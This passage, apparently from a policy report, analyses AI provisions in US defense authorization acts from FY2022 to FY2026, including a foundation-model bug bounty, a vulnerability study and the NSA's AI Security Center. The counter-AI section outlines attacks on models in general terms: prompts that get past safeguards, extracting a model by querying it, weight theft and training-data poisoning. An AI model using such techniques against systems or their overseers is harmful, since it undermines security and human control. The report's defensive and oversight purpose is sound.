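**Guidance (section 7224).** When OMB writes guidance on how agencies use AI, it must consider, but need not follow, the April 2021 update of "Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of AI", a commission paper separate from the final report. Within a year, OMB also had to find a way to ensure that AI contracts protect privacy and civil rights, settle who owns the data, and address the security of training data and algorithms. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to issue its own policies on buying and using AI.

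**Inventories (section 7225).** For five years, agencies must list their current and planned uses of AI, share the lists with each other and, as far as the law permits, publish them.

**Pilots (section 7226).** OMB had to choose four new uses of AI that link data from several sources, and start pilots within a year. One pilot had to be in logistics, such as predicting demand for food or medical supplies, and one had to come from a group that included fraud detection and grants management. Agencies also had to plan for the risk that a system would not perform as designed, had poor training data, or could be manipulated.

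In section 7227, Congress raised a limit in an existing program for buying innovative commercial products from $10 million to $25 million and extended the program to 2027.

The act's inventory requirement does not apply to the Department of Defense, and section 7228 exempts the intelligence agencies from the whole subtitle. This part of the FY2023 act cites the commission by name, but it exempts many of the agencies the commission cared about most. The contract rules and the pilots expire in December 2027, five years after enactment.

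### Intelligence agencies

Congress dealt with the intelligence agencies separately in Division F of the *James M. Inhofe National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023* (U.S. Congress, 2023), which is that year's Intelligence Authorization Act. Section 6702 gives the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the agencies, additional responsibilities for AI policies, standards and guidance.

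Section 6721 contains the main reporting requirements. Within 180 days, designated officials had to report on how their agencies were acquiring and using AI to improve the collection and analysis of intelligence, and on what they needed to speed up that work. Within two years, inspectors general had to audit each agency's adoption of AI and look for administrative and technical barriers. The Director also had to send Congress a classified report each year for four years, with an overview of foreign adversaries' progress in AI.

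The other two sections were about getting staff to use AI. Section 6717 required the Director to write a policy on including measures of user adoption in AI software contracts, so that agencies could see whether staff used the software they bought. Section 6742 called for a draft policy to promote "code-free" tools, which let people build AI applications without programming. Throughout Division F's AI provisions, Congress was mainly worried that the agencies would adopt AI too slowly.

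### A roadmap for AI in cyber operations

Section 1554 of the FY2023 act required the commander of US Cyber Command and the Pentagon's chief information officer to write a five-year plan for bringing AI into military cyber operations. The plan was due within 270 days, by September 2023, and a classified briefing to the committees within 30 days after that. The CDAO, the National Security Agency and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency also took part.

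ETO AGORA's *FY2023 NDAA, Section 1554* (2022) required the plan to address threats "to, and from, artificial intelligence systems". The plan had to cover using AI to defend the department's networks, using it in offensive operations ("cyber effects operations"), finding and fixing weaknesses in AI systems that support cyber work, and defending against adversaries' AI-based attacks. It also needed a schedule, cost estimates, measures of adoption, and a five-year assessment of the threat from adversaries' AI, with a comparison of American and foreign activity.

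Of all the provisions in the two acts, this one comes closest to Congress's later concern with AI security. But the threats from AI that it describes come from an adversary who uses AI as a weapon, not from a system that escapes its operators' control.

### Five terms, and what their absence means

The terms "foundation model", "large language model", "generative", "frontier" and "general intelligence" do not appear in sections 226 or 247 of the FY2022 act, in section 1554 or the Advancing American AI Act in the FY2023 act, or in Stanford HAI's descriptions of the other AI provisions in both years. The closest matches are coincidental. Section 227 of the FY2022 act concerns the Joint Common Foundation, and Title LXIII of the FY2023 act is headed "General Intelligence Community Matters", which refers to the intelligence agencies in general. These findings cover only the AI provisions, and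 a word like "frontier" could occur elsewhere in the 4,408-page FY2023 bill with an ordinary meaning.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The House Rules Committee's *Senate Amendment to H.R. 7776* (2022) lists meetings on the compromise text on 5 and 7 December. The House passed it on 8 December, the Senate on 15 December, and President Biden signed it on 23 December. According to the joint explanatory statement in the Congressional Record (2022), negotiators worked from a House-passed bill and a Senate amendment to it. They would have had about a week to draft and agree on any new AI provision prompted by the release.

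The FY2023 act is a fair record of what Congress wanted from AI before ChatGPT, though Congress may have been able to name these systems earlier. The commission's leaders had described a striking text generator to Congress in October 2020, and researchers at Stanford introduced the term "foundation model" in August 2021. Drafters of the FY2023 bill had more than a year to pick up the idea. "Frontier model" became common only in 2023, so its absence from the act means little.

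Drafters most likely saw language models as one more kind of machine learning, which the definition in section 238(g) already covered. The Advancing American AI Act borrows that definition. Its separate definition of "AI system" excludes common commercial products with AI built in, and gives a word processor as an example. In 2023 Microsoft began selling an assistant based on a large language model inside Word. It is at least arguable whether OMB's contract rules should cover such a product, and nobody writing the exclusion in 2022 seems to have expected the question.

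### The commission's agenda at the end of 2022

Few provisions had formally lapsed by then, since most were less than two years old. The commission no longer existed, and the JAIC, which it had worked to strengthen, had become part of another office. The bigger losses were proposals that Congress had not enacted or had enacted only in part.

| Theme | In law by the end of 2022 | Not enacted |
|---|---|---|
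| Skilled staff | Courses for senior leaders; job categories for software and data specialists | The academy for government technologists and the civilian reserve corps |
| Data and computing | Pentagon data repositories; a task force on a national research resource | The pilot of the research resource |
| Leadership | An optional steering committee | The mandatory version |
| Intelligence agencies | Reports, audits and policies on adopting AI | A joint assessment with the Pentagon of whether they could buy AI ethically |
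| Responsible use | One assessment at the Pentagon; guidance that must take the commission's paper into account | Any binding standard for vendors of AI |
| Semiconductors | Subsidies; a ban from 2027 on federal purchases of electronics with certain Chinese chips | The commission's single national strategy |

The commission's final report also supported developing autonomous weapons, on condition that commanders authorized their use and that the use complied with international law. Critics quoted in The Batch's article warned that promoting military AI in this way could start an arms race. Stanford HAI's summaries of the two acts list no provision that settles the matter.

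## How did generative AI enter the FY2024 act?

Leaders of the House Armed Services Committee released their first drafts of the FY2024 bill on 12 June 2023, a little over six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. These were the first NDAA drafts since generative AI, which produces content such as text, images and code, came into wide public use. President Biden signed the act on 22 December 2023 as Public Law 118-31. Its AI sections are the first in an NDAA to use the terms "generative artificial intelligence" and "large language models", and the first to define a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks.

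### The 2023 drafting season

Most of the new language came from the Senate. The House committee approved its bill 58 to 1 on 21 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2024 NDAA*. That day it also took up 52 cyber and technology amendments as a package, and none of the short descriptions in the House Armed Services Committee's *Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation En Bloc #1* (2023) mentions generative AI or language models. Several do concern AI. Pat Fallon of Texas proposed a pilot on using AI to plan refueling, and Jeff Jackson of North Carolina proposed a report on foreign adversaries' AI capabilities. Two others closely resemble provisions in the final act. Sara Jacobs of California proposed a process for reporting and fixing AI "deemed not responsible", and Andy Kim of New Jersey proposed a briefing to Congress on changes to the Pentagon's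 autonomous weapons policy.

The Senate Armed Services Committee had heard testimony that large models could help people make cyber and biological weapons. Its bill included a prize competition for detecting and labeling AI-generated content. Senator Angus King of Maine was a leading supporter of the competition, according to DefenseScoop's *Senators propose new DOD-led prize competition* (2023). An aide linked King's interest to his seat on the Senate's informal AI task force and his work as co-chair of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission.

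More came on the Senate floor. On 18 July, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer said that the NDAA would be the Senate's "first opportunity this year to pass real AI legislation", as the Congressional Record (2023) shows. He had written an AI amendment with Mike Rounds of South Dakota, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Todd Young of Indiana. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmakers pass AI ‘Group of Four’ amendments package in Senate NDAA*, it had four parts:

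- a bug bounty program for the Pentagon's AI systems;
- a study of vulnerabilities in military applications of AI;
- a report on data sharing and coordination;
- a report on AI regulation in the financial services industry.

The amendment went into a manager's package, a bundle of amendments that party leaders had cleared. Akin's *Lawmakers Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill* counts 51 amendments in the package, 21 from each party and nine bipartisan. The Senate passed its bill on 27 July. According to MeriTalk's *Inside the Senate NDAA*, Schumer presented the amendment as the lawmakers' first AI legislation. That claim can only be true of 2023, since the FY2021 act had a whole division on AI.

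Not all of this was a reaction to ChatGPT. According to Fox News, Rounds had worked on the bug bounty idea for more than a year by the summer of 2023, so he must have started before ChatGPT existed. He also introduced the idea as a separate bill on 26 July, which The Lobby News summarizes in *Artificial Intelligence Bug Bounty Act of 2023*.

DefenseScoop's *Compromise NDAA includes AI bug bounty program* notes that the House bill had neither the AI bug bounty nor the prize competition. Negotiators therefore took both from the Senate bill, and they also kept the vulnerability study. The data-sharing and financial services reports are not among the act's main AI sections. The House passed the final bill on 14 December.

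### Five sections, with dates

The main AI provisions are in the five sections of Title XV, Subtitle E. AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E ("Artificial Intelligence")* (2023) has the full text. Congress set most of the deadlines in days after enactment, and the table shows them as dates.

| Section | Main duty | Responsible official | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1541 | Plan how to use the CDAO's buying authority, then demonstrate a result | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; then the CDAO | 21 January and 21 March 2024 |
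| 1542 | Develop a bug bounty program for foundation models | CDAO | 19 June 2024 |
| 1543 | Set up a prize competition on detecting and watermarking generative AI | Secretary of Defense; the under secretary for research and engineering runs it | 17 September 2024 |
| 1544 | Write 14 plans, policies and pieces of guidance, and a process for testing AI | Secretary of Defense, partly through the CDAO | 20 April 2024 |
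| 1545 | Study vulnerabilities in military applications of AI | Secretary of Defense | 22 December 2024 |

Congress did not require the Pentagon to publish any of this work. The Pentagon was to brief the defense committees on most of the results. Only the vulnerability study required an unclassified report, which could include a classified annex. Outsiders therefore have few official documents showing whether the Pentagon met its deadlines.

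Section 1541 is about buying AI in general. It extended the AI office's direct buying authority under section 808 of the FY2021 act through FY2029 and required the Secretary to keep at least ten full-time employees in the office at all times. It also required the CDAO to demonstrate a working capability bought with that authority, which suggests Congress thought the office had not used its powers enough.

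Congress also changed the CDAO's position elsewhere in the act by creating a CDAO Governing Council, which Axios' *What you need to know about AI in the NDAA* (2023) lists among the notable AI provisions.

### A bounty that the Pentagon could plan and not run

Section 1542 gave the CDAO 180 days to develop a bug bounty program for the foundation models that the Pentagon was integrating into its missions and operations. Bug bounties reward outside hackers for reporting security flaws, and the Pentagon had long used them for ordinary software.

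The act requires the CDAO to develop the program, subject to the availability of funds, but only permits the office to carry it out. A further clause confirms that the department need not run the program when it integrates a foundation model, and need not use foundation models. The CDAO could therefore have complied by designing the program on paper and briefing Congress within a year.

The clause on contracts may have had more practical effect. It required the Secretary to ensure, "as may be appropriate", that the department's contracts allow participation in the bounty program. Without such a term, a company could object to outsiders attacking its model, and the program would have few commercial models to test.

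Section 1542 does not define a bug, leaving the CDAO to decide what would earn a reward. A flaw in ordinary software is usually a coding mistake that a programmer can patch, but in a language model it might be a way of phrasing a request that gets past the model's safeguards, which often has no clean fix. In July 2023, the office had already asked industry to set up a "bias bounty" to find unfair results in AI systems, rather than security holes.

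### Definitions

Section 1542 contains the first definition of a foundation model in an NDAA, and section 1545 repeats it. The definition covers an "adaptive generative model" that is trained on "a broad set of unlabeled data sets" and that "may be used for different tasks with minimal fine-tuning". Unlabeled data is material, such as web pages, that no one has marked with the right answers. Fine-tuning is extra training that prepares an existing model for a particular job.

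A system that only sorts images into categories would probably fall outside the definition, even if it learned from a huge and varied collection of data, because it generates nothing. The word "adaptive" is less clear. The sensible reading is that people can adapt the model, because the definition would miss most commercial chatbots if it required a model to keep learning while people use it. The definition sets no threshold for size, computing power or ability, so a small model that runs on a laptop qualifies as easily as a frontier model.

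The wording resembles that of IBM Research's *What are foundation models?*, which describes models trained on "a broad set of unlabeled data" and usable for different tasks "with minimal fine-tuning". The drafters may have borrowed from IBM or from a source that both used, but the similarity doesn't prove it. NIST's later glossary entry, *foundation model*, gives much the same definition in more technical terms and also lacks a threshold.

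Subtitle E does not define "generative artificial intelligence," "large language model" or artificial intelligence itself, and it does not cite the definition of AI in section 238(g) of the FY2019 act. The Pentagon could still use that definition, which Congress wrote for the department, or the civilian definition from the FY2021 act, which is in the US Code. A language model fits either definition, so the choice would seldom matter. But Congress gave the Pentagon no legal test for separating generative AI from other AI, even where it ordered a plan for generative AI alone.

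### Detecting and watermarking fakes

Section 1543 named its contest the "Generative AI Detection and Watermark Competition". The competition was meant to evaluate technology that could help the military services and combatant commands, and to move promising tools from prototype to production. Companies, universities, federally funded research centers and government agencies could take part.

The act defines detection and watermarking separately. Detection means "the positive identification of the use of generative artificial intelligence" in making digital content. Watermarking means embedding data in the content that attributes it to generative AI. Negotiators improved on the Senate committee's draft, which had defined watermarking as adding data to "detected" AI-generated content. Under that wording, someone would have to identify content as AI-generated before marking it. Under the enacted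 definition, the company that makes the generator can add the mark when the content is produced, which is how most watermarking works.

Watermarking is of limited use against an enemy, because a foreign intelligence service that makes a fake video of an American commander has no reason to mark it and can choose a generator that leaves no mark. Detection doesn't depend on the maker's cooperation, but it has to keep up with improving generators. The competition could still have helped the Pentagon label its own material or check images from friendly sources. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* lists a separate proposal from that year for a Pentagon course on digital content provenance (where content comes from), which would cover "deepfakes" made with AI.

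The department had until 17 September 2024 to set up the competition and owed Congress a first briefing on its results by 1 October, only two weeks later. Its authority to hold the competition expired on 31 December 2025, so one that started on the September deadline could have run for about 15 months.

### Fourteen assignments in 120 days

Congress gave its broadest instructions in section 1544. They cover long-standing concerns about skills, training, data and ethics as well as the new systems. Four of the 14 assignments in its first part bear most directly on generative AI or on threats from it:

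- **Generative AI.** A strategic plan for developing, using and securing it, with a policy on its use and on defense against adversaries who use it.
- **Protecting models.** A plan to protect the integrity, availability and privacy of AI systems and models, "including large language models", and the data and algorithms behind them.
- **Classified networks.** A plan to identify relevant commercial language models and make them available on classified networks where appropriate.
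- **Hostile AI.** A plan to defend the department's people, organizations and systems against "adversarial" AI, including help for its cyber red teams, the staff who test defenses by attacking them.

The third item is the clearest instruction to adopt generative AI. The Pentagon's Task Force Lima was already looking for ways to use it, but commercial models mostly ran on public cloud services that staff could not use for classified work. Congress did not order the department to buy any particular model.

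Several of the other assignments return to earlier work. The Secretary had to set up regular reviews of the Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy, write guidance on bias, and develop a common vocabulary for AI. The Secretary also had to "ensure the fulfilment" of the earlier requirement for data repositories, which suggests the work was late or that the committees doubted it. The last assignment was to clarify guidance on when people must intervene and supervise as AI algorithms generate "offensive or lethal courses of action" for tactical operations, but it set no minimum level of human control.

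The second part of section 1544 is probably the strongest text in the subtitle, and it resembles Jacobs's House amendment. It required the Secretary, through the CDAO, to develop a process under which the department must assess whether an AI technology complies with a testing framework that puts its responsible AI principles into practice. If the technology fails, the department must report and fix it. If the fix doesn't work, the department must stop using the technology until an effective fix is possible.

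Unlike the assessment that section 235 of the FY2021 act required, this process could take a failing system out of use. It applies to AI "used by the Department", with no minimum number of users and no exception for small projects. But the CDAO chooses and validates the framework, and a lenient one would produce few failures. The criteria did have to account for weaknesses that China, Russia or other adversaries could exploit with AI.

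Everything in section 1544 was due within 120 days, with a briefing 30 days later. A department can write a policy in four months, but it probably couldn't also "develop and implement" a testing process for all its AI in that time.

### The vulnerability study

Section 1545 required a study of the privacy, security and accuracy of AI-enabled military applications, and of the research they need. The Senate version assigned the study to the CDAO. The enacted text assigned it to the Secretary and required the CDAO to give an interim briefing by 19 June 2024.

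The study had to assess how far the department could explain and interpret its AI systems, including their architectures, data and algorithms. It had to judge whether existing testing, training and auditing were adequate for assessing individual foundation models over time. It also had to examine whether systems that support decisions would keep working and leave a traceable record in a "contested environment", where an enemy is trying to disrupt them. Finally, it had to list the test facilities and staff needed for continuing checks and identify research gaps that lacked funding.

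Two further items go well beyond ordinary software security. One covers interactions among several AI applications, and whether the department could detect "new, complex, and emergent behavior among individual agents". Emergent behavior is behavior that nobody designed and that appears only when a system runs or when systems interact. The other covers how "increased agency", meaning AI that does more on its own initiative, would affect the department's ability to notice such behavior. This was forward-looking in late 2023, when most people used language models as chatbots that answered one question at a time. But Congress asked only for a study of these risks, and the section doesn't limit how much agency the Pentagon may give an AI system.

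### A weakness first, a tool second

The new vocabulary appears in six places in Subtitle E. Three of them, the bug bounty, the plan to protect models and the vulnerability study, address possible model failures or attacks on models. The prize competition addresses fakes made with generative AI. The plan for classified networks covers adopting the technology, and the strategic plan for generative AI covers both adoption and defense. By this count, Congress saw generative AI mainly as a security weakness in systems it expected the Pentagon to use anyway.

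None of the six treats generative AI as a step toward more general systems. The terms "artificial general intelligence" and "frontier" do not appear in the subtitle. The closest it comes is a pair of study items on emergent behavior and agency, which concern the department's ability to observe AI systems and do not mention losing control of them. Congress also did not require a test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, although the Senate committee had heard a warning about that risk. The study of foundation models covered only risks to privacy, security and accuracy, and a model could pass on all three and still give dangerous help to a malicious user.

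The narrow scope fits the defense committees' job of overseeing what the Pentagon buys and uses. It also reflects how new generative AI was. Members were used to treating AI as software with security flaws, as the FY2023 act's plan for AI in cyber operations had done, and they applied that view to the new models.

### Changes to the autonomous weapons directive

Outside Title XV, Congress addressed Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. *Congress wants alerts on any DOD autonomous weapons policy revamps* (Vincent, 2023) reports that the Pentagon updated the directive in early 2023, for the first time since 2012. Kim's amendment responded to the possibility of further changes. It was section 266 in the House-passed bill published by the U.S. Congress, and negotiators moved it to section 251.

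AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251* (2023) reproduces the enacted section, which is a single sentence. The Secretary's 30-day briefing must describe the change and explain the reasons for it, and the duty has no end date.

It also cannot stop a change, because the briefing comes afterward. It applies only to modifications of the directive, so it would not cover a waiver or a looser interpretation of the existing text. It also did not establish whether any weapon had gone through the review since the update, which the Pentagon had not confirmed when Vincent wrote in December 2023. Congress addressed that gap only in the FY2025 act.

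The briefing duty became more important in 2026. On 5 June, President Trump ordered the Secretary to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year, as Basumallik and colleagues describe. Each review that leads to a change will require another briefing under section 251.

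## What did the FY2025 act change in how Congress treated AI security?

In the FY2024 act, Congress worried mostly about flaws in the AI that the Pentagon uses. In the FY2025 act, it also worried that adversaries might get access to powerful models or learn how to manipulate them. The FY2025 act gave the National Security Agency's AI Security Center a legal basis and wrote a policy on AI and nuclear weapons into law. The House agreed to the final text on 11 December 2024, the Senate on 18 December, and President Biden signed it on 23 December, according to govinfo's *Public Law 118-159* (2024).

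A list by ETO, the Emerging Technology Observatory, covers 26 sections of the act that deal with AI, leaving out budget lines. Many concern everyday uses such as maintenance, staff training and audits. Nine bear on advanced AI, or on how people keep control of AI in weapons:

| Section | Subject | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| 225 | Models that would be dangerous in an adversary's hands | None |
| 1066 | Yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons | First due 31 December 2025; duty ends 31 December 2029 |
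| 1087 | Working group on AI with allies | Set up by 23 March 2025; ends 30 September 2028 |
| 1531 | Making AI easier for people to use well | Briefing by 23 December 2025 |
| 1532 | High-performance computing and a roadmap for it | None |
| 1533 | Budgeting for AI data | Plan by 21 June 2025 |
| 1534 | Study of a center for AI-enabled weapons | Report by 21 June 2025 |
| 1638 | AI and nuclear weapons | None |
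| 6504 | AI Security Center | Set up by 23 March 2025 |

The section numbers are easy to confuse with those in the FY2026 act, where section 1532 bans DeepSeek. Section 6504 is in Division F, the yearly intelligence act, as the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) confirms.

### The AI Security Center

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. It had already created the AI Security Center on its own, so a later director could have closed it just as easily. General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, announced in September 2023 that the center would bring together the NSA's work on AI security, according to Defense Daily's *NSA Consolidates AI Security Activities To Enhance Focus, Nakasone Says*.

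Congress turned the center into a legal duty. The text, in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")*, works as follows:

1. The director sets up the center within 90 days, inside the agency's existing Cybersecurity Collaboration Center.
2. The center develops guidance to prevent or mitigate "counter-artificial intelligence" techniques.
3. It promotes secure ways of adopting AI among the managers of national security systems and the companies that supply the military.
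4. It takes on any other work the director considers appropriate.
5. The director may close it, but not before 23 December 2027, and only after sending the intelligence committees a report at least six months ahead. The report must give the reasons, including the center's effectiveness and what the resources would do elsewhere.

The center writes guidance and encourages people to follow it, but it can't inspect a company's model, order a repair or delay a release. Its audience includes frontier developers mainly as defense suppliers.

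What the guidance has to cover depends on the definition of counter-AI. An attacker must extract information about a system's "behavior or characteristics", or "learn how to manipulate" it, in order to subvert the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of that system or of an "adjacent" one. The last word matters because an attacker may use a model as a way into the network around it. Of the three threats that people usually have in mind, Congress named only one:

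- **Manipulation.** Congress used the word itself. An attacker who tries hundreds of prompts to find one that gets past a model's safeguards is learning how to manipulate it.
- **Theft.** The word does not appear, though "confidentiality" covers much of the idea. Someone who questions a model thousands of times and trains a copy on the answers is extracting information about its behavior. Stealing the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, fits less neatly. The weights are arguably a "characteristic" of the system, but a thief can take them through an ordinary network break-in.
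- **Tampering.** This word is absent too. "Integrity" points to it, but the definition covers finding out how to manipulate a system and, read literally, not the act of doing so. An attacker who already knows how to plant false examples in training data may not need to extract or learn anything.

The NSA can cover these cases anyway, since the director may add functions. Still, Congress amended section 6504 the following year through *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")*, which is listed in AGORA. The center must now write guidance on theft and sabotage by foreign states, as Kraus explains.

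The center was originally meant to do more. A June 2024 draft, reproduced in AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024), would have had it run a subsidized test bed where academic and private researchers could study the security of companies' proprietary models. The companies would have had to consent, and the director could have offered them contractual incentives to do so. The NSA could have restricted what researchers published only as far as necessary to protect classified or proprietary information. The draft would also have required the center to coordinate with the AI Safety Institute at NIST.

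The enacted section includes none of this. It keeps the draft's definition of counter-AI and the two tasks of guidance and promotion unchanged. The draft relied on companies' consent, so it would not have forced any developer to open a model to outsiders. But it would have given independent researchers a place to test models and some protection for publishing what they found.

### Models an adversary might reach

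Section 225 comes closest to today's debate about frontier models. It adds duties to the CDAO Governing Council, which Congress had created a year earlier. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 225*, the council must:

- identify and assess AI models and "advanced artificial intelligence technologies" that could pose a national security risk if an adversary gained access to them;
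- develop strategies to prevent "unauthorized access and usage of potent artificial intelligence models" by adversary countries;
- recommend laws or administrative action on AI to Congress and federal agencies.

Congress treated these models as valuable or dangerous in themselves. It did not limit the duty to models the Pentagon owns or uses, so the council's list could include a commercial model from an American company.

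Congress did not define "potent", set a threshold for computing power, or name capabilities such as hacking or helping with biological weapons. The council can therefore adapt the definition to new models without an amendment, but it can also define the term so narrowly that the duty covers few systems.

The council's duty to prevent "unauthorized" access would not clearly cover models whose weights a company publishes for anyone to download, because the company has authorized their use, including by users in China. The council could identify such a model as a risk, but it would then have to recommend a new law or export rule. Congress also gave the council no deadline and did not require it to report its findings.

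### A human act before a nuclear launch

Section 1638 has two parts. In a sense of Congress, members noted possible benefits of AI for early warning networks, for military planning and for modeling how nuclear weapons function, and they urged "particular care" that it not make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise. The operative part is a statement of policy. As AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces it, the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", and Congress listed three ways in which it might:

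- through the functioning of the weapons;
- through the validation of communications from command authorities;
- through "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" to use nuclear weapons.

"Positive" means that a person has to act, so a system that launched unless someone stopped it would violate the policy. The item on communications covers a separate danger, that AI might help a false order pass as genuine or might itself accept one.

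The House bill had used the more familiar phrase "human in the loop", which negotiators replaced, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Final Summary* (2024). The change probably affected the substance as well as the wording. Mondaq, a legal news site, describes the policy as keeping a human in the loop for critical actions that "inform and implement" the President's decisions. The enacted principle covers only the execution of those decisions, not the information that reaches the President beforehand.

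Under this policy, an officer who turns a key because an AI system has reported incoming missiles has taken a positive action, even if the report is wrong and the officer cannot check it. Congress did not require the person to understand the system's output or have time to question it, and it did not say how many people must act or at which steps. The policy assumes that the decision belongs to the President, but it doesn't limit how far AI may shape the options and advice the President receives.

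The policy is also weak as law because Congress wrote "should not" instead of "shall not" and attached no report, certification or limit on funds.

Encode, an advocacy group that worked with both Armed Services Committees on section 1638, takes a more generous view. Its *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* calls the section the first US policy on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The Pentagon had already committed to keeping a human in the loop in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, but section 1638 was the first to put that principle in statute. A new administration can rewrite a posture review by itself, but it needs Congress to repeal the section.

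### Lists of autonomous weapons, and a measure of human judgment

Basumallik and colleagues describe how Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research at the first and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that in December 2024 the Pentagon was still saying little publicly about the results of these reviews.

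Section 1066 requires a yearly report to the defense committees on lethal autonomous weapon systems. Each report must list the systems that were approved, granted a waiver, under review or not approved, with dates for the approvals and waivers. The text in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* requires the report to be unclassified, though the Pentagon may put details in a classified annex. The first report had to cover all earlier periods that the Secretary considered relevant.

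Congress asked for a report on "approval and deployment", but none of the four required lists covers where the military has deployed a weapon or how it performed. The Pentagon also doesn't have to explain a refusal or a waiver. The reporting duty ends on the day the fifth report would fall due, so the Pentagon could argue that it owes only four. Congress added legal reviews to the required contents in the FY2026 act, as AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* shows.

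The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but provides no scale for measuring them. Section 1531 addresses that problem as part of a broader effort on human factors, the study of how people work with machines. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle D ("Artificial Intelligence")* (2024) contains the full text of this section and the next three.

The under secretaries for research and acquisition and the CDAO had a year to brief the Armed Services Committees on existing research, its gaps, and tools for testing whether staff can use AI systems well. Within 90 days of the briefing, they had to develop and begin a plan to consider these questions early in procurement. The plan had to include guidance on creating "a framework or taxonomy" for describing appropriate human judgment under the directive. This is a modest but useful step, because the committees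 can't judge whether a person had enough control over a weapon until the Pentagon has terms for describing that control.

To keep the AI security work from holding up weapons, Congress included a closing clause that preserves the Secretary's authority to develop or buy any weapon that uses AI, including one improved by a large language model.

In section 1534, Congress was similarly cautious about new institutions. An earlier proposal would have required a center of excellence for AI-enabled weapons, but the final text only required the Secretary to decide whether one or more centers were advisable and feasible. The centers would have shared lessons across the department and worked with foreign partners, including Ukraine. DefenseScoop (2024) noted that the decision would probably fall to the incoming Trump administration.

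### Computing power for large models

In section 1532, Congress ordered the Pentagon to expand its high-performance computing, on its own bases or through commercial cloud services. Part of the new capacity must give access to modern AI chips for "training, fine-tuning, modifying, and deploying large artificial intelligence systems". The Secretary must also write a roadmap of the department's computing needs over its multiyear budget plan. The roadmap must estimate the processing that advanced AI will require, set physical and data security standards for the facilities, and identify the milestones and resources for expansion.

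Beyond planning, the section requires the Secretary to develop advanced AI systems with "general-purpose military applications" that handle several kinds of data, such as text, audio and images. The Pentagon must also avoid, as far as practical, using the new AI capacity to duplicate commercial or open source products that could meet its security standards. The department could follow both instructions by training an existing model further on military data, which the section expressly allows. Building a rival to the leading commercial models from scratch would be hard to reconcile with them. The Secretary must also consult the Secretary of Energy to avoid repeating the work of the national laboratories.

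"General-purpose" here refers to the range of military uses, not to human-level ability. Congress left "advanced" undefined, set no due date for the roadmap and didn't require the Pentagon to send it to the committees. The next year, Congress returned to the section to require the department to consider the energy needs of data centers on bases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

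Section 1533 required the CDAO to plan how programs would budget for buying and maintaining AI training data. The estimates had to include the cost of protecting government data from unauthorized use while an algorithm trains on it. This matters for security because a contractor that trains its commercial model on military data could carry some of that data into a product it sells to others.

### Sharing AI with allies

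Section 1087 began as proposals in both chambers. In the House, LaLota's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–36* (2024) proposed a "Multilateral Artificial Intelligence Working Group," and Akin's *Senate Leaders File NDAA Package with AI Provisions* describes a similar group in the Senate package. The enacted version, in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1087*, dropped the proper name and let the Secretary designate an existing group that does similar work.

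The group's members compare tools, test whether their AI systems can work together in intelligence sharing and battlefield awareness, and develop a shared strategy. Most of this work is about speed and compatibility, but in managing data the group must consider "multi-level security" for training and operational data, so that partners with different clearances can work on the same system. The Secretary must also try to ensure that technical knowledge a country produces in the group's projects stays under that country's own export laws. This reassures allies who fear losing control of their technology to Washington, but it also prevents the United States from using its own export rules to stop a partner from passing on knowledge that the partner produced.

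### A call for an AGI program, and the text that passed

On 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created in an earlier defense authorization act, published its annual report. Its top recommendation, out of 32 according to MeriTalk, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain, which would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist who covers the AI industry, called the evidence behind the proposal "threadbare".

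The recommendation came too late for the bill. Akin dates the compromise text's release to 7 December, 18 days after the commission's report, and by then both chambers' proposals were months old. The commission did not prompt the duty in section 225, which was already in the Senate committee's bill as section 242. Negotiators could in theory have added an AGI program, but one of that size would have needed appropriations as well as an authorization.

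"Artificial general intelligence" and "frontier" do not appear in any of the nine sections in the table, or in ETO's descriptions of the other AI provisions. "Frontier" may occur elsewhere in the act in its ordinary sense. The closest terms are "potent" models in section 225 and "advanced" systems in sections 225 and 1532, neither of which is defined. Negotiators also left out many separate AI bills, including the CREATE AI Act, which K&L Gates' *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025) describes as an attempt to put the national research resource into law.

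The commission wanted the government to lead a race to build the most capable AI system. In the FY2025 act, Congress instead told the Pentagon to adapt models that companies already sold and to work out which ones an adversary should not have. Two of the commissioners were still explaining the AGI proposal to the press in February 2025, before the drafting season for the FY2026 act (Axios, 2025).

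## What does the FY2026 act require for testing and protecting AI models?

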